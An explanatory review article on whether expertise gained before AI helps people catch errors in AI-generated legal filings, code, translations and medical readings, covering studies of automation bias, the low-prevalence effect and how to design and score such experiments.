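# Does expertise gained before AI carry over to checking AI-generated work?

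## What checking AI work asks of an expert

In human review of AI work, a person inspects what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Programmers read code that an AI agent wrote, translators correct machine translations, radiologists compare an AI program's reading of a scan with their own, and teachers check the marks that software has given to essays. Many of these reviewers have *pre-AI expertise*, meaning they learned the trade by doing it themselves, without AI advice or generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request). Employers and courts give that experience considerable weight, and tend to assume that work is sound if a senior person has signed it off.

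A maritime lawsuit in New York shows how the assumption can fail. In July 2025 the lead counsel on one side asked a generative AI program for an outline of a legal argument. The outline cited and quoted court decisions, and counsel confirmed in LexisNexis, a legal database, that the decisions were real and relevant. The memorandum went through more than eleven rounds of revision over the next week. Two of the quotations were invented, but nobody checked them against the opinions. The firm explained this to the judge in a filing that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) reprints, and the judge took no further action.

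Counsel's database search confirmed that each case existed and was relevant, which is what a lawyer would check in a colleague's draft. But a colleague who has found a real, relevant decision seldom invents a quotation from it, and an AI program may. The invented quotation is therefore an *AI-specific error*, meaning one that AI makes and competent people in the field seldom make, or one that AI presents in a form people seldom use.

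The same gap appeared in a case over the Trump administration's mass layoffs. A lawyer who was using an AI platform to draft a brief for the first time wrote that he had reviewed the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability" without double-checking the quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. The problem also occurs at large firms that have rules for using AI. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" when they use AI, but in April 2026 it had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for fabricated citations. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the lawyers had not followed the AI rules and that the firm's ordinary citation checks also missed the errors.

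Stories like these can't show how good experts are at checking AI work. Courts hear about the filings that went wrong, but nobody counts the invented quotations that lawyers caught before filing. Also, no novice reviewed the same drafts for comparison.

### Two questions and three jobs

People who ask whether experts can check AI work may want to know whether experts do it better than novices, who have basic training in the field but little practice. Or they may want to know whether experts check AI work as well as they check human work.

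Whether experts check AI work as well as they check colleagues' work is a separate question from whether they still check it better than novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced reviewers find 80 of every 100 real errors in colleagues' work, while novices find 40. On AI work, the experts find 50 and the novices 20. The experts are still far better than the novices, but they miss half the errors, and a manager who relies on their approval as before will let through two and a half times as many errors per hundred. Now suppose instead that the AI errors in some field are glaring, so that experts find 80 and novices 75. The experts check as well as before, but there is little reason left to pay for them.

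Choosing between reviewers requires knowing how experts compare with novices, but deciding whether to trust a finished review requires the catch rate on AI work itself and the false alarm rate (the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly marks as faulty). The catch rate isn't enough alone because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

"Checking" can also mean three different jobs. One is finding errors in AI output, which is most of the job in code review and in *post-editing*, or correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. The reviewer has a finished piece of work and either a specification or the text in the original language to check it against.

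A radiologist using an AI program sees the scan as well as the program's advice, so she can reach her own view and then decide how far to let the advice change it. She can go wrong by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored about the same on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as without it (76% and 74%). The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians did not get most of the benefit of its answers. The review also covers a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had received training in AI literacy, though Sánchez grades that evidence as no more than a signal.

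A third task, which matters to teachers and editors, is telling whether AI made something at all. It has little to do with the other two. A teacher may be quite sure that a chatbot wrote an essay and not notice that a date in it is wrong. Counsel in the maritime case knew the outline came from AI because they had asked for it, but they still missed the faulty quotations. So a study showing that experts can (or can't) recognise AI text is weak evidence about whether they catch its mistakes.

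### What research on expertise predicts

One argument for carry-over is that experts can find errors by comparing a draft with the right answer, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote the draft. A translator checking a sentence can translate it herself, and a programmer can work out what a function ought to return.

Experts also have a quicker way to check work than redoing it. Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying skilled firefighters and nurses, spent several years looking for where they disagreed about professional intuition and found less disagreement than they expected. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describes the ability to notice that a situation is anomalous as one mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, sense that a case fits no familiar category and then deliberately search for the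 diagnosis. An expert with this ability might well feel that something is off in a piece of AI work before being able to say what it is.

Older research on transfer, the carrying over of practice from one task to another, is rather discouraging, however. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every word on a printed page that contained both *e* and *s*. This is a checking task, so it is closer to the present question than most psychology of its time. Before and after the practice, the same people tried similar tasks, such as marking misspelled words or words with other pairs of letters. Some of the gain carried over, more in speed than in accuracy. Accuracy improved most notably when the new pair of letters shared a letter with the old one and the pages looked the same. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this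 to "identical elements": practice helps with a new task to the extent that the new task contains parts of the old one.

In a further experiment, one person trained for about 250 minutes by marking English verbs. Their errors on verbs fell from 22 to 11, but on other parts of speech their errors rose from 15 to 50 and their speed barely improved. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned readers not to take individual records too seriously, which seems right. The general pattern still suggests that a skill that looks like "careful reading" may be a collection of narrower habits.

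Chess research shows more clearly what those habits might consist of. In Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), a master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a chessboard for five seconds, then tried to rebuild the position from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon's explanation was that the master remembers familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units, and random boards contain few such groups.

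The result came from only three players, and later work has qualified it. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several fields and found that experts' advantage shrinks on random material but doesn't disappear. A few familiar groups turn up by chance even in thoroughly shuffled material.

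This is limited evidence about checking AI work, because remembering a position is different from finding a fault in one. Unlike a shuffled board, AI output is full of patterns an expert knows, mostly in the right places, so an expert should be able to read it quickly. But the expert may miss an error that also looks like a familiar pattern.

Kahneman and Klein give a useful test of when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Their example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit is closely relevant here. The nurses could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, and researchers eventually worked out which signs they were using. A few of those signs were the opposite of the signs of infection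 in adults, so a nurse with long experience only on an adult ward would presumably have misread them.

Someone who learned to review human work may be in that nurse's position. They should still know what correct work looks like, but they may not know where AI mistakes tend to occur or what they look like from outside. Practice alone may not fix this, because a reviewer who passes a *silent defect*, an error in AI work that gets past the checks supplied with it, may hear about it months later or never. Kahneman and Klein also point out that most professional skill is "fractionated", meaning that a person is expert in some parts of a job but not in other, closely related parts. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Both the professional and observers have trouble seeing where that expertise ends.

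The theory therefore predicts partial carry-over. It doesn't say how much, and the amount probably differs from field to field.

### How a check fails

Suppose a competent reviewer opens a piece of AI work that contains one serious error. Several things can go wrong, roughly in this order.

In human work, clumsy sentences or untidy code are a rough guide to where the thinking was weak, and a busy reviewer uses them to decide where to slow down. AI output is polished throughout, so it lacks these cues. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) explains that language models generate a likely continuation of the text so far, so faulty code looks as plausible as good code.

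Next, the reviewer looks where people tend to go wrong. Programmers slip, lose track, get overloaded or misread a specification, and Spinellis thinks a reviewer, especially a more experienced one, can probably catch most such faults by thinking about the problem differently. Sánchez draws a similar contrast in medicine between clinicians, who fix on an early diagnosis or stop looking too soon, and algorithms, which pick up biases in their training data or learn shortcuts that happen to work on that data. Both accounts rest more on argument than on measurement, and they may overstate the difference, since language models learned from human writing and many of their mistakes are ones a tired person might make. Settling this would require counting how many AI errors are unfamiliar to experienced reviewers.

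There is much stronger evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on specialists at their normal work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary screening caseload of 14 radiologists with between 5 and 30 years of experience. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 added cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in this session.

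The comparison is imperfect because one half took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that if motivation played a part, it should have helped in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The finding also fits a larger body of work. In a simulated baggage search, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that trained people, including airport screeners, show it. The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner.

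Reading code or prose is not quite visual search, so the 30% figure should not be applied to it. But as AI systems improve and their errors become rarer, reviewers may well catch a smaller share of those that remain. An experiment with a planted error in every second item is therefore likely to overstate how well its reviewers would do when errors are uncommon.

Finally, judging an answer is different from producing one. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise the change won't work. Spinellis calls this a built-in gate, and it disappears when the change arrives finished and has already passed its automatic tests. Nothing then forces the reviewer to find out whether she understands it. People often skip a check even when it is easy. In a well-known puzzle that Kahneman and Klein cite, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs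 a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, which a few seconds of arithmetic would rule out (the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20). About half the students at places like MIT and Harvard give that answer anyway, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

The reviewer's own confidence doesn't help much here. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect. When participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Most of these participants were intermediate programmers, so the figure doesn't measure how senior engineers would do, but it agrees with Kahneman and Klein's earlier conclusion that professionals' confidence is generally a poor sign of whether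 they are right.

Another hazard is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Spinellis separates errors of commission, where the person accepts something wrong that the machine proposed, such as a duplicated routine, from errors of omission, where the person overlooks a problem that the machine failed to deal with, such as a missing test. People often use "automation bias" for all the hazards above, but the narrower meaning is worth keeping because it separates problems that need different remedies. A radiologist who sees a shadow but dismisses it because the program marked the scan as clear shows automation bias. A lawyer who never opened the opinion does not, because he had no contrary evidence to override.

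### Watching a machine that does the job better

Engineers met much of this forty years ago in chemical plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained that when a computer runs a process, the human operator still has to watch for faults and take over when something breaks. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so "a formerly experienced operator" may have become an inexperienced one by the time a fault occurs.

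She reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of the people who watched them, who had learned by running the plant by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If the same is true of code or translation, then any study of today's experienced reviewers measures skills that fewer people will have in the future.

Bainbridge also saw a worse difficulty. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job properly. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how the operator could judge the computer's decision. She called this "an impossible task". AI researchers now work on a version of the same problem, called *scalable oversight*, by developing methods meant to help people supervise AI on work they could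 not reliably judge unaided. They also worry that training an AI system on human approval may make its remaining errors harder for people to see.

Bainbridge's "impossible" is probably too strong for most of the checking that people do today. She was writing about real-time control, where an operator may have only seconds, whereas a code reviewer can take all afternoon and write her own tests. Recognising a good answer is also often easier than finding one. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters could not see what Fischer or Kasparov saw on the board, but could tell that it was right once someone explained it. A similar explanation might help a reviewer check an AI system that is better than she is, as long as explanations of wrong answers are not equally persuasive.

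## How to test whether expertise carries over

To measure how much pre-AI expertise carries over, researchers should recruit both experts and novices and have every reviewer check some work made by people and some made by AI. The results fall into four cells: experts on human work, novices on human work, experts on AI work and novices on AI work.

Some items in each pile contain an error known to the researchers, and the rest are correct, so that false alarms can be counted too. The share of faulty items should be the same in both piles, and preferably as low as in real work, because of the low-prevalence effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that an AI-triaged reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may change how readily a radiologist flags a scan, without her noticing. A pile of AI work with an unusually high share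 of errors could affect a code reviewer in the same way.

### Matching the two piles

It is hard to make the AI-generated and human-written work equally difficult to check. If the AI items are longer or their errors are subtler, everyone will catch a smaller share of the errors in them, even if AI authorship itself makes no difference.

Ordinary samples won't do, because people and AI systems leave different kinds of fault behind. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares the two with automatic code-checking tools. In the human-written Python, a single warning, about code that reaches into parts of another component meant to be private, made up 202,259 of 429,247 findings. All three AI models instead produced huge numbers of functions that accept an input and never use it. (Many such warnings are untidiness rather than bugs, but the mix clearly differs.)

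Pairing each human-written item with an AI-written counterpart makes for a better test. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) paired each of 30 human-written articles with one that a language model wrote for the same title and subtitle. Participants had to say which articles AI wrote, but the same pairing would suit a test in which they look for errors.

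Researchers need to match the human-made and AI-generated work on things they can set before the test, such as length, subject and the harm an error would do. They can't match on the reviewers' success, because picking items until experts catch equally many errors in both sets would erase the effect they want to measure.

Putting the same errors in both piles shows whether the polish of AI work makes errors harder for experts to catch, but it leaves out errors specific to AI. Keeping each pile's natural errors shows how well reviewers catch the errors they will meet in practice, but if they catch fewer in the AI work, those errors could be either unfamiliar or just harder to spot. Ideally, researchers would run both versions.

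### Scoring the four cells

For each group on each pile, let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate:

$$H = \frac{\text{real errors found}}{\text{all real errors}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{correct items wrongly flagged}}{\text{all correct items}}$$

A reviewer who rejects a faulty item for a reason unrelated to its error has not found the error, so that counts as a miss. The expert advantage *A* is the gap between the groups on the same material, and the retained advantage *R* compares the gap on AI work with the gap on human work:

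$$A = H_{\text{experts}} - H_{\text{novices}} \qquad R = \frac{A_{\text{AI}}}{A_{\text{human}}}$$

If *R* is 1, the whole advantage carries over, and if it is 0, none does. The ratio is unreliable when experts were barely better than novices on human work, because a small change in the denominator then changes it a lot.

Neither *A* nor *R* takes account of false alarms. For that, researchers use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a signal from noise from how readily they report one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch over AI. Its main measure is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

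$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. So *z* of 50% is 0, *z* of 80% is about 0.84, and *z* of 10% is about −1.28. Someone who flags items at random will flag faulty and correct ones at the same rate, which gives a *d′* of zero.

Here is an invented example, in which both groups wrongly flag 10% of correct items in both piles.

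| | Experts | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, human work | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Catch rate, AI work | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| *d′*, human work | 2.12 | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| *d′*, AI work | 1.53 | 1.03 | 0.51 |

The expert advantage falls from 30 points to 20, so the retained advantage is 20/30, or 0.67. Experts are still the better reviewers of AI work, but they have lost 20 points where novices lost 10, and they now miss twice as many errors as they used to. Experts also lose more in *d′*, about 0.59 compared with 0.25 for novices (differences calculated from unrounded figures).

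The expert advantage can grow in percentage points while shrinking in *d′*. Suppose, again with invented numbers and a 10% false-alarm rate throughout, that experts catch 95% of errors in human work and novices 80%, while on AI work they catch 80% and 60%. The expert advantage is then larger on AI work in percentage points (20 versus 15) but smaller in *d′* (0.59 versus 0.80), because *d′* gives more weight to differences near the top of the percentage scale. An employer who pays for each missed error will care more about percentage points, but *d′* is probably the better guide for a claim about skill. A careful study reports both and avoids human-made items so easy that experts catch nearly every error.

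Accounting for false alarms can change the conclusion. Novices who distrust AI might catch 60% of its errors but also reject 30% of its correct work, while experts catch 60% and reject 10%. The expert advantage in errors caught is then zero, but *d′* is 1.53 for the experts and 0.78 for the novices.

A second signal detection measure, the criterion *c*, describes how much evidence a person wants before flagging something:

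$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher *c* means a more reluctant reviewer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show why *c* is worth reporting. They asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles, with or without AI help. With the AI's recommendations, people were about as accurate overall but needed less evidence before saying yes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their *c* was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as open to the shift as novices. That goes a little far, because the participants were lay people and the reported result is about how knowledge relates to *c* in general, not whether recommendations shift *c* less in people who know more.

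The value of *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, and a good reviewer may well catch ten errors out of ten. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies, is to add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. Ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same correction applies to the false alarm rate.

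### Studies with a cell missing

Few studies fill all four cells, largely because experts are scarce and expensive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Twenty of them relied on lay people or crowd workers, and the average experiment had about 309 participants. Recruiting 300 crowd workers is much easier than recruiting 30 neuroradiologists. Studies probably leave out human-made work because researchers who want to know whether an AI tool is safe see little point in collecting human errors for comparison.

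Incomplete designs can still be useful. An experiment that tests only experts, and only on AI work, gives the two rates a manager needs to judge a finished review, but it can't show that cheaper reviewers would have done worse.

If novices check the same AI work, the experiment also shows whether to hire experts or novices for the job. Dissanayake and colleagues compared programmers at several skill levels this way, but they included no human-written code. In the invented example, a study like theirs would find that experts had a 20-point advantage, but it could not show whether that advantage had always been 20 points or had shrunk from 30.

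Researchers could instead test only experts, but on both piles. They would find the 20-point fall and might attribute all of it to expertise that failed to carry over. The novices' 10-point fall suggests that about half of the experts' fall comes from AI work being harder for everyone to check.

Where AI only gives advice, as in radiology, researchers need a different comparison, so they usually have experts and novices read scans with and without the advice. This design also has four cells, and it shows how much the advice changes each group's readings. It doesn't show whether bad advice from AI does more damage than equally bad advice from a colleague, because that would take a third condition with the colleague's advice.

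Final accuracy is a poor score for such studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that explains why:

$$\text{final accuracy} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-w) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,g$$

Here $p_H$ is the person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ is the AI's. *g* is how often the person takes good advice after getting a case wrong, and *w* is how often she takes wrong advice after getting it right. The three terms cover the cases where both were right, where she correctly rejected the AI's advice, and where the AI's advice corrected her mistake. Another pair of invented reviewers works with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The expert is right 85% of the time alone, and takes 60% of the good advice and 20% of the wrong. The novice is right 65% of the time alone, and takes 80% of the good advice and 50% of the wrong. With the AI's advice, the expert is right 91% of the time and the novice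 87%. These scores are close because the AI is usually right, and they don't show that the novice takes wrong advice two and a half times as often.

### Common flaws

Years of experience are easy to record but are a weak measure of skill. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023) had 37 programmers work out what short pieces of Java code do, and scored them on correct answers per minute. The correlation between score and years of programming was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The Price of Using Students* (2018) puts the correlation for experience at around 0.30 and recommends a skills test before the experiment. Such tests are rare. According to *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), none of 63 studies of programmers that took experience into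 account measured it by performance on the task.

Sorting people into the wrong groups makes the expert advantage look smaller than it is. If a quarter of each group in the invented example belongs in the other, the measured advantage drops from 30 to 15 points on human work and from 20 to 10 on AI work. The retained advantage stays at 0.67, though it becomes harder to measure. So a study that sorts by job title may understate the expert advantage and still be roughly right about how much of it carries over.

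Self-rated skill did better than years of experience in Peitek and colleagues' experiment, despite its poor reputation, with a correlation of 0.59 when participants compared themselves with their peers. But most participants were students recruited at one university, so they shared a standard for comparison. In a more varied group, a bank's senior engineer and a keen hobbyist may both tick "advanced" and mean quite different things.

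Researchers who use a skills test to pick experts need separate items to measure how well those experts check human work. Some people score well on any test by luck and will do worse next time. If researchers use the same human-made items for both purposes, these lucky scores will make the experts seem worse at checking AI work than human work, even if they are equally good at both.

Expert groups are often very small. Dissanayake and colleagues had six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each. Even a much larger study can be too small. Suppose 20 experts and 20 novices are each given ten errors per pile, which produces 200 judgements from each group on each pile. If the judgements are independent (they won't quite be), the 10-point narrowing in the invented example has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the result is compatible with no narrowing.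 A four-in-five chance of detecting a narrowing of that size would take roughly 700 judgements from each group on each pile.

The catch rate depends largely on which errors the researchers plant. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people found and fixed from 8% of silent defects on one task to 75% on another. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted wrong scores in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked 12 people with teaching experience how far they agreed with each rating. These reviewers caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The researchers had also excluded any planted error that required outside knowledge of the subject to spot. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the errors on which domain expertise should help most, so comparing experts with novices on the remaining errors would probably understate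 the experts' lead.

Some experiments on "AI code" use no AI-generated code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 software practitioners code written by people, with parts of it labelled as the output of an invented AI tool. This design isolates the effect of the label, and reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. It can't measure how well they find AI errors, because people wrote all the code. The researchers also planted faults to make the task realistic, but did not score whether anyone found them. If a study instead uses real AI work and tells reviewers which work is AI-generated, the label and the work change together, so the study can't separate their effects. A study meant to predict practice should probably tell reviewers anyway, because they usually know at work.

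Studies of advice often test right and wrong advice on different cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, the suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the 40 main cases, as Sánchez describes. If those 12 were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have made some of their errors on them without any advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), avoided this problem by having readers rate the same blood vessels twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's false alarm and once without. But it had only three readers at each level of experience.

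Unaided readings also provide a baseline. Diagnostic Imaging reported that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged having none. Individual answers need a baseline too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can infer that she relied on it. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice. This makes them somewhat less realistic, since in many workplaces the AI's answer comes first.

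Finally, each result comes from a particular AI system, and seven of those 22 experiments only simulated one. Benk and Miller used answers from GPT-4, chosen so that 70% were right. A newer model may make fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder or easier to spot. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss testing human overseers directly to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act. They leave open how often to repeat the test, and whether every update to the AI or change of staff should trigger a new one. Anyone relying on a published catch rate has good reason to plant a few errors and measure the rate again when the model changes.

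### A checklist for reading a study

- Which of the four cells did the researchers fill? If nobody checked human work, the study can't measure carry-over.
- How did they decide who was an expert? A skills test on separate items is best.
- How many experts took part, and how many errors did each one meet?
- Where did the errors come from, and does finding them take knowledge of the field?
- Do the results include false alarms, and what share of the items was faulty?
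- Did AI really make the "AI work", and did reviewers know which work it was?
- If AI gave advice, did the same cases also appear without it, or with different advice?
- Which model did the researchers use, and how much does it resemble the one whose work needs checking now?

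## Reviewing code written by AI

On most software teams, programmers review each other's changes before merging them into the shared code. The author submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes with a short description, and a colleague decides whether to accept it. The author may now be an AI agent that took a written request, edited several files and ran the tests by itself. The reviewer still reads the requirement, inspects the change and tests it before accepting it or sending it back.

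A task from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows what each step involves. The task required a function that calculates a total for each member from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The AI agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer who reads the requirement closely will know that refunds should be subtracted, and when she inspects the code she may notice that it treats them like cancellations. If she misses that, some tests won't reveal the error either. The faulty code passed the checks supplied with the task, and it would also pass a test with a cancelled charge. She can still expose the error by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, because the total should be zero and the faulty code returns the full charge.

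Reviewers of AI-generated code can sometimes see the prompt that produced it. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, some of the code carried a false "AI-generated" label that included a prompt, and 14 of the 32 practitioners used the prompt in their review. Five compared the code with the prompt, as they would with a requirement, seven read the prompt as documentation to help them understand the code, and two did both. Comparing is probably safer, because a reviewer who reads the prompt as a description of the code assumes that the code does what the prompt asked, which she should be checking. But code that matches the prompt can still be flawed if the prompt left something out, and prompts often leave out security.

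### What AI code gets wrong

If AI makes the same mistakes as programmers, a reviewer's old habits should still work. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*. Functional bugs (roughly, code that gives wrong results) and stability bugs (roughly, code that breaks while running) came up most often. The studies attribute a substantial share of these bugs to hallucination, where the model makes something up, such as an object that doesn't exist in the program.

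Programmers seldom invent an object in this way, so this counts as an AI-specific error, but software is good at catching it. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, most of whom thought the common bug patterns were easy to identify, especially in an editor that checks code as people type. Respondents had more trouble with code that was based on a misunderstanding of the request or an unconfirmed assumption, or that left out an edge case (an unusual input, such as an empty list). These harder bugs were also the most like programmers' own mistakes.

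So AI code seems to contain some odd errors and many ordinary ones, and automatic tools remove many of the odd ones before a person looks. This is some reason to think earlier expertise carries over, since the reviewer is left with mistakes she has seen before. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the 34 respondents could only describe bugs that someone had noticed, and undetected bugs may be quite different. An ordinary mistake can also appear in an unusual place, such as the middle of an otherwise excellent function.

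Reviewers don't agree on what to look for either. Twelve of Khojah and colleagues' 32 practitioners said they judged the labelled code by different criteria, and those criteria conflicted. A test manager with six years of experience expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people but more quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or breaks the team's conventions. A developer with two years of experience expected AI code to pass the tests and still be logically wrong. Either could be right about the tools they had used, but a reviewer with the wrong expectation will spend her time on the wrong problems, such as checking variable names when the error is in the logic.

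### Programming skill and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that skill helps. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed the supplied checks in the other two, where a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

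| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The gap between the advanced programmers and the beginners is large, about 40 percentage points, but very uncertain because the counts are small. Each person had two silent defects to fix. The beginners fixed two in total, and the advanced programmers fixed eight. If one more beginner had fixed both defects, the beginners' rate would have doubled to 33%. The trend across all three levels was just statistically significant (a correlation of 0.34, *p* = 0.041).

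In this study, beginners could read and write simple scripts, while advanced programmers were comfortable writing complex programs. Nobody was older than 35, so the advanced group doesn't represent engineers with decades of practice. The score counts only defects that participants both found and fixed. Participants recognised four defects that they then failed to repair, so some of the advanced programmers' lead may come from being better at repairs.

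In contrast, people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents fixed no detectably greater number of silent defects than people who seldom did. This is a first sign that experience with AI may not substitute for knowing the field.

The experiment had no human-written code, so it can't show how much of the experts' usual advantage carried over. For a manager assigning reviews of short tasks like these, more skilled reviewers were still the better choice, but they let through more than 40% of defects.

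The researchers also traced where each attempt went wrong, and few failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 attempts with a silent defect, the participant did something beyond the mandatory check. But in 23 attempts this was generic, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 attempts the participant examined a specific risk, and 35 of these produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants looked straight at that evidence and failed to see the problem in five cases. They recognised it in the other 30 and fixed 26. (They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.)

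The largest loss therefore came from not knowing what to test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed case, and found the defect. Another ran the available tests and reported, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Choosing a revealing test seems like something people learn by writing code and watching it break, which would explain why skill helped, but this is a guess because the researchers did not analyze these stages by skill level.

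Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. It was high in 79% of the misses, and the average was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. A team lead might therefore learn more from asking "Did you check this one more closely than usual?" than "Are you sure?" However, participants gave the ratings after finishing, and finding a bug may itself make people feel thorough.

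Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped those who missed it.

### After a visible failure

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects before they had seen a visible failure (38.9%) as after (40%).

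If the effect is real, a single success was enough to end it. This would be a problem for people reviewing the output of good AI systems, because the item just before a faulty one will nearly always be correct. This pattern also fits the low-prevalence effect.

Feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success on silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but more of their checks targeted a relevant risk, and they interpreted the results better. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice with the format could account for part of the rise. Reviewers at work seldom get this kind of feedback, and they are not told that a third of the code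 contains a trap.

### An experiment where experience did not help

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for skill. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope people can review a few short assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program. This only works if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

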